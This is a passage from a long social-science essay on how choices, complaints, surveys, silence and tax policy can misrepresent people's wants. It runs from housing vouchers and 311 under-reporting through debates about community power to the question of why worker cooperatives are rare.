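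The housing and food results are compatible because different obstacles can keep people from a nominally open option. Most shoppers could already reach a supermarket, so building one nearer added little to their menus. The voucher holders had no reliable way to get through the search for a home. Information and money made little difference to them, and an analyst who had tested only those would have wrongly concluded that the families didn't want to move. The supermarket openings are limited as evidence about taste for the same reason, since they tested distance but not other possible obstacles, such as a lack of time to cook.

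### Income and willingness to pay

In the grocery model, households in the poorest quarter would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories to replace the least healthy diet with the healthiest, and households in the richest quarter would pay $1.14. The most that people will pay for something depends on how much a dollar matters to them as well as on how much they want it, so these figures don't show that rich households care almost three times as much about healthy food.

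Suppose a person with income y has utility ln y, plus v if her neighbourhood has a clinic. The most she would pay for the clinic, w, leaves her exactly as well off as she would be without it:

ln(y − w) + v = ln y, so w = y(1 − e^(−v)).

Her willingness to pay is proportional to her income. If v = 0.01, it is $199 for someone with an income of $20,000 and $1,990 for someone with $200,000, although the clinic adds the same amount to each person's utility. Suppose that nine people with the lower income want the clinic, and one person with the higher income would lose as much utility from having it next door as each of them would gain. The nine would pay a total of $1,791 to have it and the one would pay about $1,990 to prevent it (he would require slightly more as compensation for accepting it), so an economist who added up the dollars would advise against the clinic.

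The richest quarter of American households have, on average, far more than 2.7 times the income of the poorest quarter. If willingness to pay for a healthy diet rose in proportion to income, as in the formula, the grocery figures would be consistent with poor households caring about healthy food at least as much as rich ones. But willingness to pay may well rise more slowly, and then something other than income would have to account for some of the difference. Allcott and colleagues find that education is associated with about 20% of the difference between income groups in demand for healthy food, and nutrition knowledge with another 14%.

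An economist can correct for income by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. With the formula above, dividing each sum by the person's income would put the ten neighbours back on the same scale. But she has to choose the weights using a theory of how much money matters to different people, because she can't infer that from their payments.

What people offer to pay is limited by what they have, which is a particular problem for egalitarian proposals because their main beneficiaries usually have the least money to offer. Existence-value surveys like those used after the *Exxon Valdez* spill would have this problem if they asked about redistribution. A poor respondent who would gain enormously from a programme might offer only $20 for it because she has nothing more to offer. Even if the figure were corrected for her lack of money, it would not show whether she thinks she is owed the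 programme.

### Needs that nobody reports

So far the analyst has at least known what people did. Often she has only the records of those who came forward. Cities, for example, rely on residents to report fallen trees and broken water pipes. If N problems occur in a neighbourhood and residents report a share r of them, the city learns of

C = N × r.

Sixty reports could mean that residents reported 80% of 75 problems or 40% of 150. The housing example has the same form, since the analyst saw only the product of access and preference. A city that sends its crews wherever the reports come from will neglect places where people seldom report.

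*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate need from people's readiness to report it. Several people often report the same fallen tree. The first report shows that the tree exists, and how quickly further reports arrive shows how readily people there report such things. The researchers prove that an analyst who discards the duplicates can't separate need from reporting using the remaining records.

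In their model, reports about a fallen tree arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day until someone deals with it, so the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days. The best estimate of λ is the number of further reports divided by the number of days during which they could have arrived:

λ = (reports after the first) / (days observed after the first report).

Suppose the city knows of 60 fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods and follows each tree for ten days after its first report, which gives 600 days of observation in each neighbourhood. If 120 further reports arrive in the northern neighbourhood, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day, and the average tree there lies for five days before anyone reports it. If only 40 arrive in the southern one, the rate is 0.067 and the average wait is 15 days.

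The count has to leave out the first report, because a tree enters the records only when someone reports it. The choice of when to stop counting can also bias the estimate. If the analyst stopped just before each tree's second report, she would find no duplicates, however readily people reported. Liu and colleagues stop when the city inspects or works on the tree or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, and prove that this kind of rule does not bias the estimate.

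The analyst can also estimate how many trees fell by assuming that neighbours clear away any unreported tree after ten days. The chance that someone reports a tree in time is then 1 − e^(−10λ), or 86% in the north and 49% in the south, so the 60 known trees imply about 69 fallen trees in the north and 123 in the south.

The researchers analysed reports about street trees in New York and more than 900,000 reports to two city departments in Chicago. After they allowed for the type of problem, residents of downtown Manhattan reported about three times as fast as residents of Queens. In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were more densely populated, richer and whiter, and where more people had been to college. People also reported dangerous problems faster.

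Part of this pattern may arise because a fallen tree on a crowded street has more potential reporters, however willing each person is to complain. The reporting rate therefore measures how well the reporting system works in a place, not how public-spirited its residents are. This hardly matters for the city's purposes, because the tree lies there just as long either way, but it would matter to someone who took the low rate in Queens as a sign that people there care less about their streets.

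The method can also fail where it is most needed. If nobody in a neighbourhood ever reports anything, there are no duplicates to count. If residents report only the most obvious problems, the duplicates will reflect how fast they report those, and the estimated reporting speed for other problems will be too high.

Another approach is to find evidence that doesn't depend on residents. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with ratings by government inspectors, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably prompted. The ratings can be used to check the complaints where inspectors have visited, and the model uses the relation between the two to estimate conditions elsewhere. But inspectors can only rate what the city has told them to look at.

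The correction matters more as cities automate their complaint systems. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) proposes software for sorting complaints in New York and includes a measure of whether the software treats neighbourhoods equally. Because the measure compares the number of complaints the software passes on with the number received, a neighbourhood that rarely complains can look well served. The paper therefore recommends first correcting the data with the duplicate-report method.

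### People who leave no data or give no answer

In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, the legal scholar Jonas Lerman (2013) describes a similar gap in commercial data. He contrasts a professional in Manhattan, whose phone, bank cards and online accounts record much of what she does, with a poor worker in Camden, New Jersey. The worker is paid in cash, uses cash on the bus and has no computer or mobile phone, so hardly any of the worker's daily choices reach a database. Lerman worries that businesses and governments will plan around people like the professional and overlook people like the worker, whereas most writers on such data worry that companies know too much about people like the professional.

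Survey researchers can find him, but he may not answer all of their questions. In *Silent Voices*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky (2002) examined who gives no opinion when asked about welfare policy in American surveys. He found that people with little money and people committed to equality were less likely to give an opinion, though they were also the most likely to favour a larger welfare state. The published results therefore gave too much weight to its opponents, a problem Berinsky called exclusion bias.

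He did not think these people were indifferent. To answer a question about welfare policy, people have to connect their own circumstances and values to a particular proposal, which is easier for those with more education and time for politics. In his view, American political culture also makes it easier to argue against welfare spending than for it. Someone may know that her wages don't cover her rent and still say "don't know" when asked whether the government should guarantee jobs. This is different from having a clear opinion and being afraid to give it.

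Nonresponse can change a survey's results. Suppose a survey reaches 500 poor people and 500 rich people. Among the poor, 300 people answer, and 70% of them support a larger welfare state. Among the rich, 450 people answer, and 40% of them support it. Support among all respondents is then 52%. Weighting the two groups equally raises it to 55%.

The adjustment is right only if the silent people in each group think like those who answered. If 90% of the 200 silent poor people would support a larger welfare state after thinking it over, then support among the poor is 78% and overall support is 59%. The answers can't show whether this is so, and Berinsky had to estimate the views of silent people from what else the surveys recorded about them. Such estimates are less certain than answers. Some people who say "don't know" have no opinion, and counting them as supporters would attribute to them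 a view they don't hold.

### Why reweighting cannot restore a missing option

Analysts usually reweight the data when a group is underrepresented. If only a quarter of poor families appear, the analyst counts each of them four times. This works well for missing families when those who do appear resemble those who don't, but it doesn't correct for the options that were missing from their menus.

In the earlier example, landlords in B turn away three-quarters of poor families. Suppose the city has 200 rich families and 800 poor ones, and the records cover every rich family but only a quarter of the poor ones.

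| | Rich | Poor | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the city | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Families in the records | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Living in B, according to the records | 120 | 30 | 150 (37.5%) |
| Living in B, after reweighting | 120 | 120 | 240 (24%) |
| Would choose B if they could | 120 | 480 | 600 (60%) |

Reweighting correctly estimates the share of the city's families who live in B, which is 24%. But if the analyst treats this as the share who prefer B, reweighting has moved her estimate from 37.5% to 24%, further from the true figure of 60%, because it gives more weight to the people whose choices are the weakest evidence of what they want. Correcting for missing people can therefore make an analyst more confident that poor people don't want an option that is unavailable to them.

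For an option on nobody's menu, the arithmetic is even simpler. If c_i is 1 when person i chose the option and 0 when she didn't, and w_i is her weight, the estimated share is

Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i.

Every c_i is 0, so the estimate is 0 whatever the weights.

Surveys can avoid this problem by describing an option that doesn't exist, and weighting the answers then makes sense. But questionnaires also limit the options people can choose. If one asks only whether to raise benefits, cut them or leave them alone, a respondent who would rather have a say in how her employer sets wages can't record that preference. Similarly, a complaint form may have a box for a broken boiler but none for a tenancy law that the tenant considers unfair. Reaching more tenants would improve the count of broken boilers but still wouldn't record objections to the law.

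Software that infers people's goals from their behaviour can also get the menu wrong. Much of it uses a version of McFadden's logit formula, with a robot or recommender system in place of the transport planner. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is mistaken about which options a person had. Some mistakes did no harm on average, but others led the robot to infer the opposite of what it should have. Some recent critics would rather not start from preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and suggest asking them to judge which norms AI systems should follow. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose recording values in a structured form, along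 with their justifications. In their example of schools, political pressure over test scores narrows the options that parents and voters consider, so they don't express a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. Asking for reasons could reveal such a wish, which would not appear in any record of school choices. But their approach is still mostly theoretical, and it would require people to put their values into words, which Berinsky found hardest for those with the fewest resources.

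## Claims that fear and unequal power keep out of the record

Unlike many of Berinsky's silent respondents, some people know what they think but keep quiet because an employer could sack them for saying it or because they expect to lose. An analyst who counts only open demands will miss these people. American political scientists argued about this problem in the 1960s and 1970s while studying who held power in ordinary towns.

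### Counting wins and losses

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. According to *Power: A Radical View* (Lukes 2021, first published in 1974), Dahl recorded whose proposals succeeded in each decision, whose failed and who blocked the proposals of others. He treated the people with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. Different people won in each field, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that any dissatisfied group could almost certainly find a politician to speak for it.

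Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby argued that open conflict is the nearest thing to an experiment on power. If two groups want different things, an observer can see which one gets its way. This is close to revealed preference, applied to politics. Polsby had good reason to insist on behaviour, because a researcher who can overrule people about their "real" interests can explain away any evidence against his theory. If workers disagree with him, for example, he can say they are deceived.

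But what people propose depends on what they expect others to accept. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) describe a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. He wins every time, though he may have little power over them. A weak group's record can mislead in the same way. Tenants who want rent control but expect the council to reject it might ask for a bench instead, and get one. Dahl's tally would count this as one success and no defeats.

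### Demands that never reach the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for what happens when a community's values, customs and distribution of power stop a grievance from becoming a public issue. They took an example from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. School administrators there had serious complaints, but rural values dominated the town, few of its leaders were professionals, and by custom it settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators kept their complaints to themselves. Because nobody had ruled against them, a researcher who studied only decisions would have missed their complaints.

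An interviewer could still have learned what the administrators wanted by asking them in private. Bachrach and Baratz later wrote that if a researcher finds no conflict, open or hidden, she should presume that people agree with the existing arrangements. Steven Lukes objected that people may have no complaint because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think their position is natural or that God intended it. In his view, the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict by shaping what people want.

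Three tenants illustrate the disagreement. The table gives each side's answer when asked whether a tenant has an unmet interest in rent control.

| Tenant | Dahl and Polsby | Bachrach and Baratz | Lukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for rent control and loses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants it but tells only her sister | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has never imagined it, but would want it if she could choose freely | No | No | Yes |

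Lukes's answer in the last row depends on a claim about what the tenant would want in other circumstances, so he needs evidence for that claim.

### The objection that non-events cannot be observed

Polsby pointed out that for every event in a town there are infinitely many things that didn't happen, so somebody has to decide which of them matter. He was willing to count outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but thought his side's methods would usually find those anyway. He objected to letting outsiders pick outcomes that residents had shown no interest in, because researchers would then find whatever they were looking for.

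In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), Raymond Wolfinger added a problem of inference. Suppose a theory predicts that poor residents will demand higher taxes on the rich, and they don't. Their silence could mean that somebody's power stopped them or that the theory was wrong about what they wanted. Wolfinger also complained that nobody had done field research explicitly on nondecisions, and argued that the necessary data would be hard or impossible to collect. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the concept of nondecisions for conflating covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works.

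Bachrach and Baratz had already replied that observers can see the grievance and the customs that hold it back, even though they can't see the nondecision itself. That reply works for the Springdale administrators, who knew what they wanted. Lukes replies more generally that even if nobody can show that power caused a silence, it may still have done so. But he accepts that anyone who blames power must support the claims that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently and that some identifiable mechanism prevented them.

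### Dirty air in two steel towns

Matthew Crenson tried to supply both kinds of evidence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no such organisation when it acted.

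US Steel seldom intervened openly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing, which left the campaigners with nobody to fight. Crenson concluded that for years the company's reputation for power was enough to stop people from raising the issue. He then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test the pattern more widely, and found that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

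The comparison largely answers Polsby's worry about outsiders choosing among infinitely many non-events, because Crenson picked a demand that similar people in a neighboring city had actually made. It also helps with Wolfinger's problem, because the theory predicts where silence should occur, not merely that there will be some. But the inference from East Chicago to Gary has the same weakness as any forecast based on choices made in another region. East Chicago's residents may have cared more about clean air than Gary's did, in ways that their measured characteristics don't show.

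They may also have had less to lose. Lukes thinks that Gary's citizens would obviously have preferred not to be poisoned, provided they kept their jobs. Suppose a steelworker in each city earns $6,000 a year and would give up $100 of it for clean air. The Gary worker thinks that controls would bring a 5% risk of losing his job, an expected loss of $300 a year, so he stays quiet. The East Chicago worker, whose city has several employers, puts the risk at 1%, or $60, and supports controls, though he values clean air no more than the Gary worker does. Wolfinger could say that the Gary worker simply prefers his job, and Crenson could say that the company's dominance made him choose between his job and his health. Both would be right. His silence shows how he ranks the options he thinks he has, which don't include clean air with a secure job.

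Crenson's case was easy in one respect because hardly anybody wants to breathe smoke. It is much less obvious that workers would want a share in running the steel mill. If an institution exists nowhere and nobody has proposed it, researchers also have no comparison case like East Chicago.

### A quiet valley

Comparing one place at different times is another way to study silence. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) examined the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Facing South's *In Appalachia* reports that a single London company owned about 85% of the valley's land, and that these roughly 50,000 acres yielded more than 2.2 million tons of coal a year. Gaventa wanted to know why such inequality had produced so little protest.

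Gaventa's explanation follows Lukes, who supervised his research. As he later summarised it, elites first won open decisions about the valley's resources, then used their position to keep threatening issues off the agenda. Over time, people came to feel powerless and to accept an unjust situation. Each stage makes the next more likely. Someone who loses every fight may reasonably stop fighting, and her children may never learn that there was a dispute.

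Gaventa found evidence in the area's history that he couldn't have got from a single survey. Miners had joined a wave of union protest between 1929 and 1933, until the coal companies and their allies put it down. The later quiet therefore can't simply mean that people had always been content. It is harder to show that defeat changed what they wanted. The angriest families may have moved away, and those who stayed may have wanted the same things as before but judged that they had no chance. In Lukes's terms, the quiet is good evidence that somebody suppressed demands, but much weaker evidence that anybody reshaped them.

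The political scientist James Scott thought Gaventa had asked the wrong question and overlooked resistance that the valley's people hid from both researchers and the company. Scott found it more puzzling that people with so little power so often act as if they could change their situation. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) calls Scott's criticism one of the most useful his book received, and accepts that a researcher who looks for quiescence may underestimate resistance.

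Votes and local campaigns give different pictures of the valley's recent politics, and neither can replace the other. In 2016, Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the four counties that include the valley. Over the preceding decades, residents had also founded campaigns against destructive mining and unequal taxation, two of which grew into statewide organisations. They had also set up a community land trust to take some land out of corporate control. Gaventa warns that someone who studies only local campaigns can overestimate their importance, since the anger behind them has had little effect on national politics. In *Power and Just Transitions*, Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026) return to the valley after the decline of coal and find that new forms of power have appeared there while old ones remain.

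Lukes suggests looking at what people do when control weakens or when they see a way out. Observers often thought that even the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system accepted the hierarchy, but the sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that lower castes frequently tried to rise by adopting the diet and rituals of Brahmins, which the system forbade in theory. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables also converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality and offered an escape from caste. Lukes also cites the effects of giving lower castes the vote.

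A caste that copies Brahmins wants a higher place for itself and may be content to have others below it. Conversion to a religion that rejects caste is stronger evidence of a wish for equality, though a convert might mainly have wanted better treatment for her own family. Both actions show that people did not accept their own position, but not whether they objected to ranks altogether.

### Ten people who want the same reform

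Lukes is concerned with people whose wants have changed, while the economist Timur Kuran studies people who hide what they still want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants because of social pressure. His model explains how a society can look contented until shortly before a revolt.

Suppose ten villagers all privately want a land reform. Each places a value v on saying so, because she dislikes pretending. Speaking also brings a penalty of 10 − n, where n is the number of people who have already spoken, because a landlord can punish one critic more easily than nine. A villager speaks once v is at least equal to the penalty, so her threshold, the number of others who must speak first, is 10 − v.

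Suppose the ten values are the whole numbers from 10 down to 1, so the thresholds are the whole numbers from 0 up to 9. The villager with threshold 0 speaks first. That leads the villager with threshold 1 to speak, those two lead the villager with threshold 2 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If one villager's value of speaking falls from 9 to 8, that villager's threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first villager still speaks, but nobody else is willing to be second, so the process stops. The average value of speaking falls only from 5.5 to 5.4, but the number of open supporters falls from ten to one.

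If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or less, speaking stops at the smallest n for which F(n) = n.

| People who have spoken, n | F(n) in the first village | F(n) in the second village |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the second village, only one person speaks up. If a visitor joined that person, there would be two speakers, and everyone else would follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a similar crowd doesn't.

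An observer who counted open supporters in the two villages would conclude that the reform was ten times as popular in the first. She would be just as wrong if the villagers' wishes were identical and the landlord had frightened one person slightly more. Open support can also overstate private support. Once nine villagers have spoken in favor, a tenth villager who privately opposes the reform may join them because silence has become dangerous.

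Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies the model to the fall of communism in eastern Europe. It cites a poll, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. This fits a society where people had hidden their views from one another, but also one where many people changed their minds quickly. Memories of what one thought before a revolution are unreliable evidence, since people afterwards benefit from having opposed the old government. Another weakness is that the model can fit silence with any number of hidden supporters, so a researcher needs evidence from a setting where speaking is safe.

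A list experiment can estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion without requiring anyone to admit to it. Researchers give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive one. Using this method, Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in 2015, within 10 percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Most of his apparent support was probably genuine at the time, so an analyst can't assume that people under an authoritarian government secretly oppose it.

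Elsewhere, researchers have found substantial concealed support for more equal treatment. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most of the young married men they studied in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though the law had not changed. A second speaker in the village would have a similar effect. However, the researchers had to know which reform to ask about, and many of the men were deciding what their wives could do. The study measured the women's own claims much less directly.

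### What people say among themselves

Scott thought powerless people leave more evidence than political scientists usually notice. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described two years in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, where combine harvesters had taken away much of the paid work that poorer families depended on. The poor were usually polite in front of rich farmers, but among themselves they called these farmers greedy and complained that the rich no longer gave work or charity as they should. Scott later called these two ways of talking the public and hidden transcripts.

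The villagers also acted on their complaints in ways that were hard to punish. Some worked slowly or stole rice. Groups of women who transplanted rice by hand tried to avoid working for farmers who had hired the machines, but gave in when the farmers threatened to bring in outsiders. Scott interpreted such acts as everyday resistance. If he was right, they are a kind of revealed preference, since people took risks and gave up wages to do them.

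But the same act can have several motives. A labourer who steals a sack of rice may be protesting against his employer or may be hungry. Scott replied that poor people can't separate the two, because their struggle with the rich is largely about food and work. That is reasonable, but an observer still can't infer a political aim from a theft. A pattern of targets is more informative. Hunger alone would lead people to steal from whichever barn was easiest to enter. It would not explain why the women singled out farmers who used combines. A desire to keep their jobs explains that better than a general dislike of the rich does.

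In *Language and the "Arts of Resistance"* (1995), the linguistic anthropologist Susan Gal objected to Scott's treatment of what people say away from the powerful as their authentic view. A labourer among other labourers also has an audience, and may exaggerate his contempt for the landlord to keep their respect. In Kuran's terms, people can falsify their preferences among their peers as well as in front of the powerful. Lukes rejects Scott's broader claim that the dominated always and everywhere resist, openly or covertly. Some villagers may mock the landlord in private while others accept their position, and a villager who mocks her landlord may resent him and still think that there must be landlords.

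The villagers mostly appealed to customs under which the rich owed the poor work, loans and gifts. These were real claims that no market record would have contained, but the villagers were asking for decent treatment within a hierarchy. A researcher looking for support for equal landholding could easily have mistaken these claims for it.

### Reading values from a tax schedule

Because individual behaviour can hide so much, some economists study a society's laws instead. Setting taxes means trading one group's income against another's, so a government's choices might show how much it values each group. Economists express this as a welfare weight, the value a government apparently places on an extra dollar for a person, compared with a dollar of public revenue.

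For example, suppose the tax rate on income above $200,000 is 50%, and people above this line earn $400,000 on average. If the government raised the rate to 51% and nobody changed their behaviour, it would collect another $2,000 from each of them. But they would now keep 49 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, a fall of 2%. If each 1% fall in what people keep reduces their earnings by 0.25% (an elasticity of 0.25), average earnings would drop by 0.5%, or $2,000, and the government would lose $1,000 in tax on them. It would therefore gain $1,000 from each high earner, who would be about $2,000 worse off.

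If the government thinks that 50% is exactly the right rate, it must regard that gain and that loss as equally important. A dollar in a high earner's pocket therefore counts for 50 cents. The general formula for the top rate is

g = 1 − e × a × τ / (1 − τ),

where g is the weight, e the elasticity, τ the tax rate, and a the average income of high earners divided by its excess over the line (here 400,000 / 200,000 = 2). Economists use similar calculations for lower incomes.

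The answer depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity, e | Extra revenue per high earner | Implied weight, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,600 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | $0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −$400 | −0.2 |

A government could set the same 50% rate whether it values a rich person's dollar almost as much as its own or not at all. In the last row, cutting the rate would help high earners and raise revenue, so a government that knew this and kept the rate would seem to want them to be worse off. But a government that kept the rate might instead believe that the elasticity is lower. Manski's work on untried taxes showed that economists know less about how people respond to taxes than their models imply.

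Floris Zoutman, Bas Jacobs and Egbert Jongen (2016) applied this approach to the Netherlands in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*. Dutch parties submit their election programmes to an official economic institute, which calculates the effects of their tax and benefit plans. This let the researchers infer weights for each party as well as for the existing system. All the parties gave more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The parties' weights hardly differed from those implied by the taxes already in force.

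Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl (2016) calculated such weights for American taxes from 1979 to 2010 in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*. They had hoped the weights might spare economists from choosing a moral standard, but found the results difficult to use that way. Either the weights do not express moral judgments that economists should adopt, or some of the standard assumptions behind the calculation are wrong, and the tax data can't show which.

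The Dutch result has at least three plausible explanations, and the parties' weights can't separate two of them. Voters may share the view that working families with middle incomes deserve more help than people who don't work. Or parties may favour middle-income households because there are many of them and they might change their votes. For example, a party's weight for a group might be the value it places on the group multiplied by the group's political influence. If the poor have an influence of 1 and the middle has 2, a party that values them at 1.5 and 1 gives them weights of 1.5 and 2. If both groups have an influence of 1, a party that values them at 1.5 and 2 gives them the same weights. The two parties would propose the same taxes, although the first cares more about the poor and the second cares more about the middle. Like the share of families living in a good neighbourhood, the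 weight depends on two things, only one of which is a preference.

The third explanation is that parties considered only small changes to the system they had inherited, which would keep their weights close to the existing ones whatever they valued. Zoutman and colleagues think that politics is essential to understanding their results, and the small differences between parties make it hard to treat the weights as a full statement of anyone's ideals. Election programmes are better evidence than enacted laws, because a party can propose policies it lacks the votes to pass. But Dutch parties govern in coalitions, so they have reason to propose what a partner could accept. Suppose a party favours a $50,000 grant for every young adult but leaves it out of its programme because no partner would agree to it. That party gets the same welfare weights as one that has the same tax plans but opposes the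 grant.

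## Whether the rarity of worker-run firms shows that workers do not want them

In most rich countries, workers can legally start a firm and run it together, yet worker-run firms employ less than 1% of the workforce in most of North America and western Europe. This is a hard case for anyone who explains a missing institution by a lack of options, because this option seems to be open to everybody. A Dutch party may leave a grant out of its programme because no coalition partner would accept it, but workers don't need a coalition partner to start a firm.

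A worker cooperative is a firm whose workers control it, usually with one vote each, and share its profits. Olsen's *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (2013) estimates that Americans have founded roughly 2,000 of them since the late eighteenth century. Steven Deller and colleagues tried to count all those still operating in 2009 and found 223, with a total of 2,380 workers.

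### The argument from rarity

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if a cooperative promised a good return, somebody would finance it. Investors would not withhold money to protect capitalism, he thought, because they "act in their personal and not their class interests". The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1979) argued similarly that if giving workers seats on company boards benefited both workers and shareholders, firms would do it without being required to by law.

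Some socialists want an economy of cooperatives that compete in markets. Elster (1989), in *From Here to There*, states the challenge most directly, although he favours cooperatives: workers could begin building such an economy now, so if they don't, "doesn't it prove that they do not want it?"

The argument is stronger than it may look, because workers' desire for a cooperative should help it survive. If each member would give up $2,000 a year in pay for a vote in running the firm, the cooperative could pay $2,000 less than its competitors and still keep its workers, so it could survive even if it were slightly less productive. Even if only one worker in twenty felt this way, cooperatives could employ 5% of the workforce, many times their current share.

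How much rarity shows depends on how likely it would be if workers did want cooperatives. Let "wanted" mean that many workers would choose a cooperative at the pay it could really afford. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that cooperatives are wanted, and that unwanted ones would be rare 90% of the time (governments or enthusiasts might keep some going). If r is the chance that wanted cooperatives would be rare anyway, Bayes' rule gives

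P(wanted | rare) = 0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5 × 0.9) = r / (r + 0.9).

| Chance that wanted cooperatives would be rare anyway, r | Probability that they are wanted, given that they are rare |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 50% |

If founding a cooperative is easy, r is low and the rarity of cooperatives is strong evidence that workers don't want them. If barriers would make cooperatives rare 80% of the time even when workers wanted them (r = 0.8), their rarity should hardly change our minds. But barriers alone don't make rarity evidence that workers want cooperatives. Even in the last row, it leaves our estimate unchanged. The dispute is therefore about r, and to estimate it we have to look at what happens when workers try to start a firm.

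### Savings, credit and risk

Suppose ten workers need $500,000 of equipment, or $50,000 each. Olsen gives a simple condition for them to expect their money back. Leaving out interest and the other uses they might have for the money, if the firm costs k to start, earns a profit of π a year and lasts t years, they need

π / k ≥ 1 / t.

About half of new business establishments in the United States close within five years. Founders who expect theirs to last five years need an annual profit of 20% of their investment, or $10,000 each, to recover it. An establishment that has already survived five years has about an even chance of lasting another twelve, and an annual profit of 8.3% would be enough to recover the investment over those twelve years.

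A single entrepreneur faces the same condition, so that condition alone doesn't explain why cooperatives are rarer than other firms. But investors can bear the risk more easily than members can. An investor can spread $50,000 over fifty companies, while a member who puts her savings into her own workplace can lose both her savings and her job if it fails. She also may not have $50,000, and lenders want collateral. Olsen reports that the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that cooperatives are rare in large part because people with little wealth can't borrow enough to found firms.

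The history of American cooperatives fits this explanation. Those founded before the 1930s were nearly all manufacturers, but the hundreds that appeared in the 1970s were mostly shops and services, which need less equipment. Around 1980, members and their friends and families supplied 70% of the money. A general lack of interest would not explain why workers kept founding cooperatives mainly where they were cheap to start.

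Other firms may also try to crush a cooperative. In nineteenth-century Wolverhampton, competitors sold below cost to ruin a group of cooperative lockmakers. John Stuart Mill sent the lockmakers £10, explaining that he did not want to protect them from fair competition. Elster uses the case against Nozick. He agrees that investors seldom act for capitalism in general, but the Wolverhampton employers had a local interest, since they stood to lose workers or have to pay them more. Suspicion alone can also harm a cooperative. A supplier who thinks that banks won't lend to it will demand cash, and a bank that expects suppliers to demand cash will charge more for a loan. Elster guesses that discrimination has mattered a good deal but admits that nobody can measure how much.

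Workers founded far more cooperatives when others helped with money or organisation. The Knights of Labor, an American labour organisation, helped found about 200 in the 1880s. During the Great Depression, federal money supported another 225 to 250, which had more than 12,000 members at their peak. This suggests that the usual number of cooperatives understates how many workers would join one. It is weaker evidence that workers preferred cooperatives to ordinary jobs, because many in the 1930s had no ordinary job to turn down. Federal support ended in 1938, and all the cooperatives it had supported seem to have disappeared by the end of the Second World War.

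### Who decides what kind of firm to found

Workers usually choose among jobs that somebody else has created, so whether a firm is worker-run depends first on its founder's preferences. Suppose a woman has an idea for a business that would earn $200,000 a year after paying ten people, herself included, normal wages. If she owns the firm, she keeps the $200,000. If she founds it as a cooperative, her share is $20,000. Her nine colleagues might each value a vote at $5,000 a year, but that comes to $45,000, far less than the $180,000 she would give up.

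In principle, the nine could buy their way in by paying the founder the $20,000 a year in profits that each would receive. She would lose nothing, and they would get their votes at no net cost. But once they had a majority, they could vote to stop paying her, so she would want the money in advance, which brings back the problem of savings and credit. All nine could therefore want a cooperative, at a price the founder would accept, and still end up working for an ordinary firm.

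Workers who start a firm together face a different problem, which Olsen takes from the economist Gregory Dow. Somebody has to find people with the right skills who trust one another, negotiate the rules, look for a lender and install the equipment. As in the isolation paradox, whoever does this work bears the burden while everyone in the group benefits. A single wealthy owner can set the rules alone and hire people afterwards.

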